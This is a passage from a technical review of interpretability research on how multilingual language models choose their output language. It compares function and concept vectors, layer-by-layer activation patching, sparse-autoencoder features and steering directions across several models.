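The zeros aren't very surprising, because two random sets of five heads would almost never share one either. But they do show that being influential doesn't make a head likely to be among the most invariant. Longer lists overlap more than chance predicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 would share about 10. But most heads have an AIE near zero, so the overlap at the top matters more.

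Concept vectors were also more stable across formats than function vectors, but the researchers had selected the concept-vector heads for that stability. The main contrast was between prompt formats rather than languages. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the 2025 study, function vectors still grouped by relation across languages as long as the questions were open-ended.

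The similarity between vectors is also a poor guide to their effects. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built task vectors from differently worded English prompts in six models. The similarity of two vectors hardly predicted how well a vector from one wording worked on prompts with the other.

### What the two vectors do to "salty"

Steering is a more independent test. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed three English antonym pairs with two English–French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model leaned towards translating. It gave 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector taken from separate prompts in one of the three formats. These are the largest gains in probability, in percentage points:

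| Vector | From English prompts | From French prompts | From multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carried some information about the answer's language as well as the antonym relation. With the concept vector from the same prompts, the relation carried over but the answer stayed in English.

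A Spanish version of the experiment supports this reading of concept vectors. The prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish–English translations, and adding concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). It seems that the vectors strengthen the antonym task and the rest of the prompt determines the language.

The results suggest that the heads that drive behaviour also carry the output language, while the more abstract heads largely don't. In the two large models, function vectors from French prompts made the French version of the answer substantially more likely across relations, while concept vectors barely changed its probability. The language effect was negligible in the 7B and 8B models.

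Even in the large models, the function vectors don't seem to represent French specifically. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French answers almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, although a vector that represented Spanish should have favoured Spanish words. The researchers suggest that the vectors carry a general signal for translation or for a foreign language. If so, the model got French from the translation examples in the prompt.

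A prompt can also override the signal. In another test on Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers took heads' average outputs on French prompts and patched them into corrupted English ones. Patching the best single head raised the probability of the right English answer by 0.41, which should not have happened if its output had fixed the language as French. The signal may affect which language the model writes in only when the prompt already contains both languages.

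### Whether the invariant heads matter at all

Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, and patching never identified their heads, even between formats. The researchers conclude that these heads don't appear to drive the model's behaviour in these tasks. They suggest that the invariant heads might detect the relation for the influential heads to carry out, or might form a backup circuit that normally does little.

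A follow-up by several of the same researchers makes it harder to defend the claim that the invariant heads "do little". In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on abstract patterns, such as completing "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" with "risk". They set heads to zero in order of patching score or concept score, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random heads. Removing the heads with the highest patching scores lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random ones. Removing those with the highest concept scores lowered it by up to 20.7 points more, and on average the loss exceeded the random control in all 17 models.

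Removing the most influential heads still did more damage, but removing the invariant ones also did considerable damage. The patching and ablation results can both be right, because patching tests whether heads are sufficient for a behaviour and ablation tests whether they are necessary. But the largest effects came after removing 12.5% and 19.5% of all heads, which is hundreds of heads in a large model. Sets that size must share some members, so part of the damage from removing invariant heads may come from influential ones among them. The random heads used for comparison also weren't matched by layer.

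A low AIE can also hide a real contribution. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some candidate heads in three Pythia models support the right answer while others oppose it. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy. The two groups' contributions can largely cancel out, leaving a small total effect.

### Function vectors across languages

Other studies also find that function vectors carry much that several languages share. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, made translation vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each vector raised correct translations in the model's ranking of possible next words in ten languages, including Hindi and Arabic. Six to eight of the top ten heads for each language pair were the same for every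 pair. A word can rise thousands of places and still be an unlikely choice, so the higher rankings don't show that the model would write in all ten languages, but they do fit the finding that a vector from Spanish prompts can promote French.

In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found similar transfer when models labelled the emotions in a text. A vector from Chinese examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on Chinese text from 18.4 to 43.5 out of 100, and one from English examples raised it to 44.2. But the model chose its labels from a list in the prompt, so the vector didn't need to set the output language.

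None of these experiments searched for the heads that choose the language. In the "hot → cold" example, the corrupted prompt breaks the relation but keeps the same English answers. A head that only signals "answer in English" would therefore not restore the correct answer and would get a low AIE. If function vectors carry the output language, that is a by-product of selecting heads that carry the relation.

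Researchers can locate a model's choice between two foreign languages in its residual stream. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) used examples such as "water → eau", from which the model had to infer the output language. Swapping a small set of directions in the residual stream switched the output between French and Spanish in about two thirds of cases, while swapping all the other directions never switched it.

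In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing example translations of whole sentences, which they corrupted in two ways. One version had correct translations in a mixture of languages, and the other had translations in the right language but with the wrong meaning. Using patching, they found one set of heads for the target language and another for the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads of each kind had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, so a little under a quarter of each set was shared. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found other individual heads that mainly set word order and only weakly favour a language.

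Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the language heads. After they removed 1% of all heads, chosen for their effect on language, Gemma-3-12B switched between several languages within a sentence when translating out of English, even though the prompt named the target language. When translating into English, it stayed in English, probably because English is its default. This is much closer to a test of language control than the "salty" example, and it supports the localised-abstraction account's claim that a small set of components matters.

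There is less evidence about how abstract those components are. The output of the top language head was similar for prompts with the same target language, even when the source language differed. But all 20 translation directions had English on one side, so only English appeared as a target with more than one source. For other languages, the evidence is more indirect. In Gemma-3-4B, the top language head's vector for Swahili promoted English words such as "Tanzania" and "Kenya", which suggests that the vector represents more than Swahili spelling.

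### What this means for the surface-invariance account

*Causality ≠ Invariance* found that, in four models, the attention heads that best restored a task were different from those that represented it most consistently. This is good evidence against a general rule that the most influential components are the invariant ones, which Verma and colleagues come close to stating in the summary of their neuron experiments.

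The finding that the abstract heads leave the output language alone is much weaker evidence against the surface-invariance account of language control, because the study selected those heads for a different kind of invariance. The concept score is high when a head gives the same output on English and French antonyms. The output of a head that did this perfectly could not indicate which of the two languages to write in, so the finding follows almost directly from how the researchers chose the heads. The study did not score heads on whether they distinguish languages regardless of script or word order, and its French, Spanish and English prompts all use the Latin alphabet.

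Verma and colleagues disabled neurons rather than attention heads, and their models were much smaller than the 70B and 72B models where the language effect in function vectors appeared. Influential heads could therefore carry surface features in a large model even if invariant neurons kept a small one writing in Hindi.

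## Copying activations between prompts to find when the language is set

Researchers can copy a model's whole residual stream at one token position from one prompt into another, one layer at a time. If the first prompt calls for Italian and the second for Chinese, the earliest layer at which the copy makes the model write Italian shows how deep in the network the language is set, though not which neurons or heads set it. The method can also show whether the language is set before or after the content, and the studies seem to disagree about the order.

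### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, read the internal states of Llama-2 with the logit lens. In one task, they gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower), and checked at every layer how likely "花" and "flower" were as the next word. On average, neither the Chinese nor the English word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose, and the Chinese word rose sharply only in about the last five layers. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, English led in layers 41 to 70 and Chinese in layers 71 to 80.

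Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. They don't conclude that the model works out its answer in English and then translates it. They measured how closely each internal state lines up with the directions that determine the next word, on a scale where a typical word's own vector scores 100%. The states scored about 20% until the switch to Chinese and about 30% after it. Most of each state therefore holds information that the lens can't detect, which could include the target language.

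Later work with similar tools also places the change near the output. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) used a trained version of the lens on Llama3-8B. When the model answered in the right language, words in that language overtook English ones in the last few layers, but English words stayed ahead when it answered in the wrong language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) found that the switch came within the last four layers of Aya-23 and the last three of Llama-3.1. These results show when words in the target language become readable, but the model could have set the language much earlier.

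### Italian before the book

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by patching Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of a German word, such as "book", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of a different French word, such as "lemon". They copied the state at the last token of the Italian prompt into the Chinese prompt, at one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. The model's most likely answer depended on the layer:

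| Layer copied | Answer | What came from the Italian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12 to 16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The language |
| 17 to 31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The language and the word |

At this position, the language is set about five layers before the word. It is also set far earlier than the lens suggested for the same model, where the Chinese word became likely only near the output. In a control experiment, Dumas and colleagues copied in states from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages. Doing this at layers 0 to 11 didn't reduce accuracy, so through layer 11 the last position seems to hold only the information that a translated word comes next.

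They also tested whether the model ties a word's meaning to the language it read the word in. They patched at the word to be translated, using the average of its states from five prompts with different pairs of languages. The model became more likely to give the correct Chinese word, as did five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. If each state had mixed meaning and language inseparably, averaging should have garbled the meaning. The result is good evidence that the concept of a book doesn't depend on the language, but it leaves open whether the model represents Italian in an equally abstract way.

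The gap between choosing the language and choosing the word was less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The stage at which these models wrote "limone" was weaker, so they may choose the language and the word in overlapping layers.

### Four kinds of donor

A copied state can change the output for several reasons, because it carries the content of its own prompt, the language and anything else the prompt requires. Qian and Scherrer separated these by copying four kinds of state, which they call donors. They used sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then patched the failing prompt with one of these donors:

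| Donor | What goes into the failing prompt | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the successful prompt for the same sentence | The language and the right content |
| Shuffled | The state from a successful prompt for a different sentence | The language and the wrong content |
| Mean | The average of all the successful states, rescaled to a normal length | The language and no particular content |
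| Mean difference | The failing state plus (average successful state − average failing state) | The language, as one added direction |

If the matched donor works better than the shuffled one, the difference must come from the content of the sentence. If all four donors work equally well, the content doesn't matter. The mean-difference donor also tests whether the effect needs more than one direction, because it adds the same vector to every failing state and changes nothing else.

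Qian and Scherrer changed only one vector in one layer, at the last token of the prompt (the colon after the name of the target language). They made this change while the model produced the first token of its translation, then let it run normally.

#### English at layer 16, content at layer 17

In six of the 22 pairs of directions, the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one for another language. The researchers scored the output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words from 0 to 100. Before layer 15 of Gemma's 34 layers, no donor raised the score by even 2 points. These are the gains at the next two layers:

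| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Activations copied from a prompt with a different sentence improved the translation as much as activations copied from a prompt with the same sentence. So the copied activations must have supplied only the language, while the model took the content from the failing prompt. Adding a single direction to the activations was also enough to improve the translation.

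Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. In seven other pairs, both prompts asked for the same language, so a patch couldn't improve the score by changing the language. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points, while the shuffled one made it 2.4 points worse. In the English pairs, the matched donor also began to outperform the shuffled one at layer 17, after the switch to English was complete.

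A reading test gave a much larger effect. Qian and Scherrer took multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the matched state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while the shuffled and mean donors stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. This supports the view that content becomes available at layer 17. But it can't show that language comes before content, because the model answered with a letter from A to D. The copied state may have transferred just that letter, which is much simpler than the meaning of a sentence.

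Qian and Scherrer describe the signal at layer 16 as a default towards English. The logit lens partly supports this. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the output. But a default that was the same for every prompt couldn't explain the patching result, because swapping in an identical signal would change nothing. By layer 16, the state must already differ between prompts that ask for English and prompts that ask for another language. In one of the six pairs, the failing prompt asked for Nynorsk, which uses the same script as English, so the difference can't be only in script.

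#### A specific language near layer 24

When the successful prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch usually came at layers 22 to 24, and it was less reliable. Even at the best layer, patching changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in only 44% of cases and from Khmer to Hindi in 42%. It rarely worked between closely related languages, changing the output from Nynorsk to Swedish in 12% of cases (about 18 sentences) and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8% (about 12 sentences).

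The estimate of layer 24 for closely related languages is therefore based on few outputs, but the logit lens gives it some independent support. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic letters was at most 10% through layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% near the output. Letters found in only one of two related languages also became distinguishable starting at layer 24.

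The effect may be weak partly because the patch applied only to the first token. An English word at the start of a reply may be enough to keep the rest in English. But many Swedish and Norwegian sentences begin with the same word, and after that the model can still use the name of the language originally requested. Gurgurov and colleagues saw a similar limit when they patched script heads, which worked far better at every token than at the first alone. The low success rate may therefore be better evidence of how the model keeps to a language than of where it distinguishes Swedish from Norwegian.

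#### The same order in two other models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the layers at which each effect appeared:

| Effect | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Transfer of content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

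The order is the same in all three models, but the depth varies. In Llama, the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor was already slightly better than the shuffled one at layer 13. The advantage was only 0.7 points out of an effect of 46.6, but it makes the boundary between language and content less sharp. The bottom row again depends on the two pairs of related languages, which had only 46 and 45 sentences in Llama.

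### A direction without matching features

The mean-difference result shows that one direction is enough to switch the output to English at layer 16. Qian and Scherrer next tested whether a few SAE features make up that direction. For each layer, they selected three to seven features that were clearly active on the relevant languages. They then removed the features for the failing prompt's language, added those for English, or did both.

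At the layer where the switch appears, the matched, mean and mean-difference donors put 76 to 97% of outputs into English. With the selected features, only 0 to 5% were in English, the same as without any intervention. Using up to 100 features, a smaller or larger dictionary, or four times the strength made no difference.

They also measured how much of the direction the features could reproduce in principle. Let *r* be the average successful state minus the average failing state, and let the columns of *X* be the directions of the top 50 features. The score is

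*R*² = 1 − (smallest possible value of ‖*r* − *Xβ*‖²) / ‖*r*‖²

where *β* can give the features any weights. A score of 1 means that some combination of the features reproduces the direction exactly. The average was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features therefore describe the English direction worst at the layers where it starts to control the output. Doubling the number of features raised the score at layer 15 only to 0.54.

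Closely related languages gave the opposite result. At layers 24 and 25, the top 50 features reproduced 91 to 95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian. But adding or removing these features didn't change the language, and copying the whole matched state changed it in only 6 to 7% of cases at that layer. When Russian-to-English was the successful direction and Ukrainian-to-Chinese the failing one, the same kind of patch at the same layer switched 76% of outputs to English. The features encode a difference between Ukrainian and Russian, but either the model doesn't use it at that position or patching the first token isn't enough to show that it does.

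Features were more useful for separating content from language. Qian and Scherrer removed from each matched state the features that were active on fewer than 90% of the sentences for that pair. These features should mostly represent the particular sentence. Removing them at layer 16 improved the result by 4.6 points and kept the switch to English, but removing them made the result 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features gave a worse result at every layer. Like the donor experiments, these results place the arrival of content at layer 17.

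The failure to find features for English is specific to these autoencoders. They reconstruct Gemma's states well, with an error of 4 to 10% of the state's length. But the difference between two prompts may also be a small part of the state, so some of the English direction could fall within the error. Results from the other models don't resolve this because their autoencoders were less accurate. Selected features also failed to switch the output in Qwen, but its autoencoders had errors of 27 to 55%. In Llama, the errors were so large that Qian and Scherrer did not run the test.

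### Word order before language

Translating "the green car" into French requires more than French words, because the noun comes before the adjective ("voiture verte"). *Separating Syntax from Language* tested whether a model settles the word order separately from the language. One prompt gave the English sentence "I saw the green car" and the beginning of its French translation, up to the article. The other did the same for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first ("rode stoel"). The next word then reveals the word order, the language and the concept at once:

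| Language and concept | Noun next (French order) | Adjective next (Dutch order) |
|---|---|---|
| French, green car | voiture | verte |
| Dutch, green car | auto | groene |
| French, red chair | chaise | rouge |
| Dutch, red chair | stoel | rode |

Without patching, the French prompt leads Llama 3 8B to "voiture" (car). When the researchers copied states from the Dutch prompt into the model's run on the French prompt, patches in the early layers changed nothing. From layer 14 the model preferred "verte" (green), which is French and still describes the green car, but follows Dutch word order. From layer 17 it preferred "groene" (Dutch for "green"), and from layer 19 "rode" (Dutch for "red"). In this example, the patches changed the word order first, then the language, then the concept.

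They repeated this with three constructions (adjectives and nouns, verbs and objects, and modal verbs) in Llama 3, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a balanced mix of languages. They report the same order in eight of the nine combinations of model and construction. The exception was Llama 3 on verbs and objects, where word order and language changed at the same layer.

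The evidence is weaker than the count of eight out of nine suggests. The researchers placed each stage at the layer where patching most raised the probability of the relevant word. When only word order changed, that rise averaged at most 0.10, compared with 0.04 to 0.52 when the language changed too. The word-order rise rounded to zero in two of the three mGPT cases, so the layer where it peaked means little there. With modal verbs, the effect in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse appeared only when the Dutch-style donor prompt put the main verb first, not in the opposite direction. The separation is clearest for adjectives and nouns in Llama 3.

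The logit lens supports the result for that construction. When Llama 3 translated "the red apple" from German into French, the middle layers favoured the English word "apple", which matches French word order, where the noun comes first. When it translated from French into German, they favoured "red". The model had apparently selected the next word to write while the logit lens still showed that word in English. It may have used French grammar to do this, or something simpler, such as a pointer to the next source word to translate.

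Single attention heads seem to carry part of this signal. When the researchers patched each head in layer 14 of Llama 3 separately, one head raised the probability of words that fit the copied word order far more than the average head did. Aya Expanse had a similar head in layer 15. In mGPT, the effect was spread across several heads, and the strongest also affected the language.

To test whether these heads depend on the language, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average for another target language. For a translation into French, they might use the average for Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, or for German, which doesn't. The choice between noun and adjective shifted more when the two languages had different word orders, while the choice of language hardly shifted. The effect was small, and it was absent in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse when German was the original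 target. The heads' average outputs also weren't more alike for languages with the same word order, so there is little sign that the heads hold a common code for "noun first".

### Whether language or content comes first

These studies report different orders, partly because they use "language" and "content" for different things:

| Study | What counts as language | What counts as content | Order |
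|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | The Chinese word is the most readable | The English word is readable | Content, then language |
| Dumas and colleagues | Italian instead of Chinese | The word to translate | Language, then content |
| Qian and Scherrer | English or another language, then a specific one | The sentence, or the answer to a question | English or not, content, specific language |
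| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Dutch instead of French, for example | The object and its colour | Word order, language, content |

The results of Wendler and colleagues and those of Dumas and colleagues are compatible, though they appear to conflict. The logit lens shows which word can already be read from a hidden state, while patching shows what information in that state the later layers use. A state can specify Italian as the output language many layers before the lens decodes an Italian word from it.

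Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, seem to add another conflict. They copied the state at the last position between prompts about facts in two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM. In the middle layers, this often produced the answer to the copied question in the language of the other prompt. For example, copying the state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt that asks for the official language of France would give "París", because the state contained the question but not yet the output language. Somewhat later in the layers, copying the state from the same English prompt into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany would give "Berlin", the English spelling, because the state now contained the output language but not yet the answer, Paris.

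Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found, but here the relation the question asks about (capital of) comes before the language, and the answer comes after it in both studies. The nearest equivalent to the relation in a translation prompt is the task of translating, which both of Dumas and colleagues' prompts shared. Fierro and colleagues make much the same distinction between relation and answer when they interpret the state at the last token as a function that the model then applies to the subject.

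The remaining disagreement is harder to explain. In Llama 3 8B, *Separating Syntax from Language* found Dutch at layer 17 and the concept at layer 19. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Qian and Scherrer found content at layer 14 and the choice of a specific language at layer 24. Part of the difference comes from their criteria for when content arrives. Qian and Scherrer use the first layer where the right sentence helps more than the wrong one, by about 2 points in Llama. In the Dutch example, the concept counts as arriving only when it changes the most likely word. Content could start to arrive at layer 14 and still not determine the word until layer 19.

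The studies also tested different languages. Qian and Scherrer's layer 24 comes from pairs such as Swedish and Nynorsk, which are much harder to tell apart than Dutch and French or Italian and Chinese. In Gemma, they found that widely used languages in Latin script switched early, at layers 15 to 17. Apart from English, that group seems to include only one pair, a switch from Chinese to German. If German behaves like English, the result for Italian is unsurprising. But they located the switch for that pair by comparing the number of Latin letters with the number of Chinese characters, so a reply that was briefly in English would also have counted as a switch.

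A model probably doesn't set the language all at once. In all of these patching experiments on translation, broad distinctions, such as English or not, are available before the content of the answer. It's still unclear whether finer distinctions come later, because the evidence for that comes mainly from patches that seldom changed the language.

### A layer is not a component

These results locate language control by depth. In Gemma-3-4B, replacing one vector after layer 16 can switch a reply to English, while replacing it a few layers earlier has no effect. But that vector has 2,560 dimensions and contains the summed output of every head and neuron that has written to that position. Like steering, this kind of patching can't show whether few or many components carry the signal, so it can't distinguish between the two accounts.

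The layer where a patch starts to work also isn't necessarily where the model computes the language. Suppose the model identifies the target language at layer 5, at the token that names it, and a head copies this information to the last position at layer 16. A patch at the last position after layer 10 would fail because the head would still copy in the original language at layer 16, while a patch after layer 16 would succeed. The experiment would therefore find the layer where the information reaches the last position, eleven layers after the model identified the language. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge this limit, and add that a failed patch doesn't show that a signal is absent, since other positions or several layers together may carry it.

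Finding the components requires patching them separately, as Lasnier and colleagues did with attention heads. For translation from English into French in Gemma-3-4B, the two heads with the largest effect on language were in layers 17 and 24. If the two studies number layers the same way, the second head is in the layer where Qian and Scherrer found the choice of a specific language, so it is a good candidate for the component that passes on that choice. Neither head is in layer 15 or 16, so they don't explain the switch to English, but a search based on French might miss the components that do.

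A small set of heads can also control the output language separately from the meaning, even in layers where the residual stream contains both. Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no instruction to translate it, and added the usual outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of meaning heads. The model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction, but adding only one of the two sets worked badly. When they took the language outputs from one pair of languages and the meaning outputs from another, the model usually still wrote in the language that the language heads specified.

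## Pushing activations towards another language

Steering, unlike patching, changes an internal state along only one direction, so it tests whether such a small, simple change is enough to make a model write in another language. Several studies found that it often is, and some conclude that a compact part of the model controls the output language.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The simplest language direction is the difference between a layer's average activations in two languages. Srivastav instead used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The vectors came from 20,000 pairs of sentences in United Nations documents. From the top 150 directions at each layer, Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages, measured by the gap between their averages relative to the spread within each language.

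Let *d* be this direction, with length 1 and pointing towards Chinese, and let *μ* be the average of all the activations. The position of a state *h* along the axis is

*z* = (*h* − *μ*) · *d*

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*h*(new) = *h* + *α* Δ *d*

Here Δ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, so a strength *α* of 1 moves the state by that distance. Projecting the direction out removes the state's position along the axis:

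*h*(new) = *h* − *z* *d*

For example, suppose each state has only two numbers, with an English average of (1, 1) and a Chinese average of (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *d* = (0.6, 0.8), Δ = 5 and *μ* = (2.5, 3). An English state at (1.8, 0.4) has *z* = −2.5. Steering it with *α* = 1 adds (3, 4) and gives (4.8, 4.4), where *z* = +2.5. Projecting out the direction from this new state subtracts (1.5, 2) and gives (3.3, 2.4), where *z* = 0. Neither operation changes anything the model stores at right angles to the axis, so all three states lie one unit to the same side of it.

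A *z* of 0 is the midpoint between the two languages, so projecting out the axis moves a typical Chinese state halfway to English rather than leaving it with no language. On average, this is the same shift as steering towards English with *α* = 0.5.

### Where a direction is enough and where the model needs it

Srivastav tested two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B with 24 layers and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 16, and generated more than 1.26 million texts at different layers, strengths and prompt formats. The prompts were FLORES sentences, 500 pairs for English and Chinese and 100 for English and Spanish. These are the shares of Chinese characters in Qwen's output after steering at layer 18 with a strength of 5:

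| Prompt and target | No steering | Language axis | Random direction of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, towards Chinese | 0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese prompt, towards English | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

The random directions show that a disturbance of this size doesn't usually change the language. But they are a weak control, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any particular direction the model uses. Steering along the direction from English to French would be a stricter test, because it would show whether the Chinese axis represents Chinese or only "not English". In Llama, random directions partly changed the language in the late layers, so the effect there is less specific to the axis.

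Removing the axis had a much more limited effect. In Qwen's early and middle layers, it left the share of Chinese characters at 89%. At the last layer, it reduced the share to 17.6%, and most of the output switched to English. Removing it at Llama's last layer reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav reports no random-direction control for these removals.

In Qwen, adding the direction worked best in layers 17 to 23, while removing it had a clear effect at layer 24. One reason could be that later layers restore the removed signal, which is not possible after the last layer. Later layers can still get information about the language from the prompt or from other directions in the same state. Srivastav also suspects redundancy, because removing a single axis did not fully suppress Spanish.

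The size of the change could also explain the gap. Removal moves a typical state by half the distance between the languages, whereas the successful steering at layers 17 and 18 used strengths of 2 to 5, moving it four to ten times as far. Moving the state only half the distance towards English at layer 18 might have failed too, so the lack of effect from removal there is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the direction.

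The last layer is also a special case because its output feeds almost directly into the scores for the next token, so the axis there may be little more than the direction that makes Chinese tokens more likely than English ones. Steering at a strength of just 0.5 made 98.1% of the characters Chinese, and stronger steering made the model repeat itself.

That half-step also raises doubts about what removal shows. It should take a typical English state to the midpoint of the axis, where removal also takes a Chinese state. Yet English prompts produced Chinese after the half-step, and Chinese prompts produced mostly English after removal. So the midpoint Srivastav calculated from the United Nations sentences probably isn't neutral when the model is writing a reply. Srivastav interprets the switch to English as the model's default once the Chinese signal is gone, but removal could also have pushed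 the state too far towards English.

#### What English and Spanish can show

Steering between English and Spanish also worked. At layer 17 of Qwen, steering towards Spanish with a strength of 3 raised a language classifier's Spanish score to 1.000, and several settings for steering towards English reduced it to 0.000. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, so a change of script can't explain this. The steering could be pushing towards typically Spanish words or away from English in general. Testing the axis on French or Portuguese prompts would help distinguish these possibilities.

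The layers where steering worked also depended on the languages. Steering Qwen from English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and steering it from Spanish to English worked in layers 12 to 17. If one component set the language for every pair, we might expect the same layers to work each time. The difference is only weak evidence against such a component, because the axis was a different vector for each pair and each layer.

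Some of the replies changed language partway through. One that Srivastav steered from Spanish to English began "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy". Another, which was meant to be in English instead of Chinese, started with a Chinese sentence and Bob Dylan's name in Chinese, then continued in English. A classifier score for a whole reply can hide such mixtures.

Srivastav also argues that steering changes the language without changing what the model is trying to do. The evidence is that Llama refused a Spanish prompt in Spanish, and refused it in English after steering at layer 5. However, the prompt was a harmless sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes, and the English refusal mentioned child abuse. After steering at layer 9 with a strength of 2, the model stopped refusing and asked for more context, so in this example steering changed the model's behaviour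 as well as its language.

### The smallest push that works

Ordinary steering moves every state by the same amount, even one that is already close to the target language. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, adapted a method that calculates the smallest sufficient change for each state. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two languages apart, using 997 sentences in each. Let *w* · *x* be the log-odds that the classifier gives the target language for a state *x*, and let *c* be the log-odds that the researchers require. The smallest change that reaches *c* is

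change = ((*c* − *w* · *x*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, if *w* · *x* is below *c*

and no change otherwise. If *w* has length 1 and a state's log-odds are −2.5, requiring a probability of 90% (log-odds of 2.2) means moving the state 4.7 units along *w*. A state that already scores above 2.2 stays where it is.

To test the method, they gave models a short story in one language and steered them to write the last sentence in another, without any instruction to switch. A sentence counted as a success only if it met three conditions:

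- A language classifier identified it as the target language.
- Its meaning was closer to a plausible ending than to an implausible one.
- It was not unusually improbable according to an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it.

The score uses an n-gram model to compute perplexity because a neural model can give repetitive text a misleadingly low perplexity. This makes it much harder for broken text to score well than if the score used a language detector alone.

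The experiments covered eight models and all 12 pairings of English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, with 1,512 stories for each. The method did better than adding the difference between averages in five models, about equally well in Qwen-3 8B, and worse in EuroLLM 9B and Gemma-3 1B. All of the comparisons were with other steering methods, so they show which kind of push works best but don't test whether the direction is special.

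The results also don't show that a tiny change is enough. The method makes the smallest change that lowers the classifier's probability for the original language to a chosen limit, but the best single setting used a very strict limit, one in 100 million, and steered every layer after the embedding. That limit requires log-odds of about 18.4 against the original language, compared with 2.2 for a 90% probability against it.

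With EuroLLM, the method worked when the target was English, and from English to Spanish, but not for the other pairings. These failures are more informative about language control because the method, by construction, moves every state it steers to where the classifier is almost certain of the target language. An accurate classifier can therefore label a state as Hindi even when that state doesn't lead the model to write good Hindi.

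Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have detected differences that don't affect the output. They also point out that a classifier trained on two languages has to put every other language on one of its two sides. Its "Hindi" side may cover anything that isn't English, including states for French or German, so the nearest point on that side may not produce Hindi.

### Steering with sparse features

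In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, that a "sparse, low-rank control circuit" determines a model's default language. They tried to make Hindi or Spanish the default in Llama-3 8B for prompts that don't specify a language. For Hindi, they measured the default as

Δ*M* = total probability of Hindi tokens − total probability of English tokens

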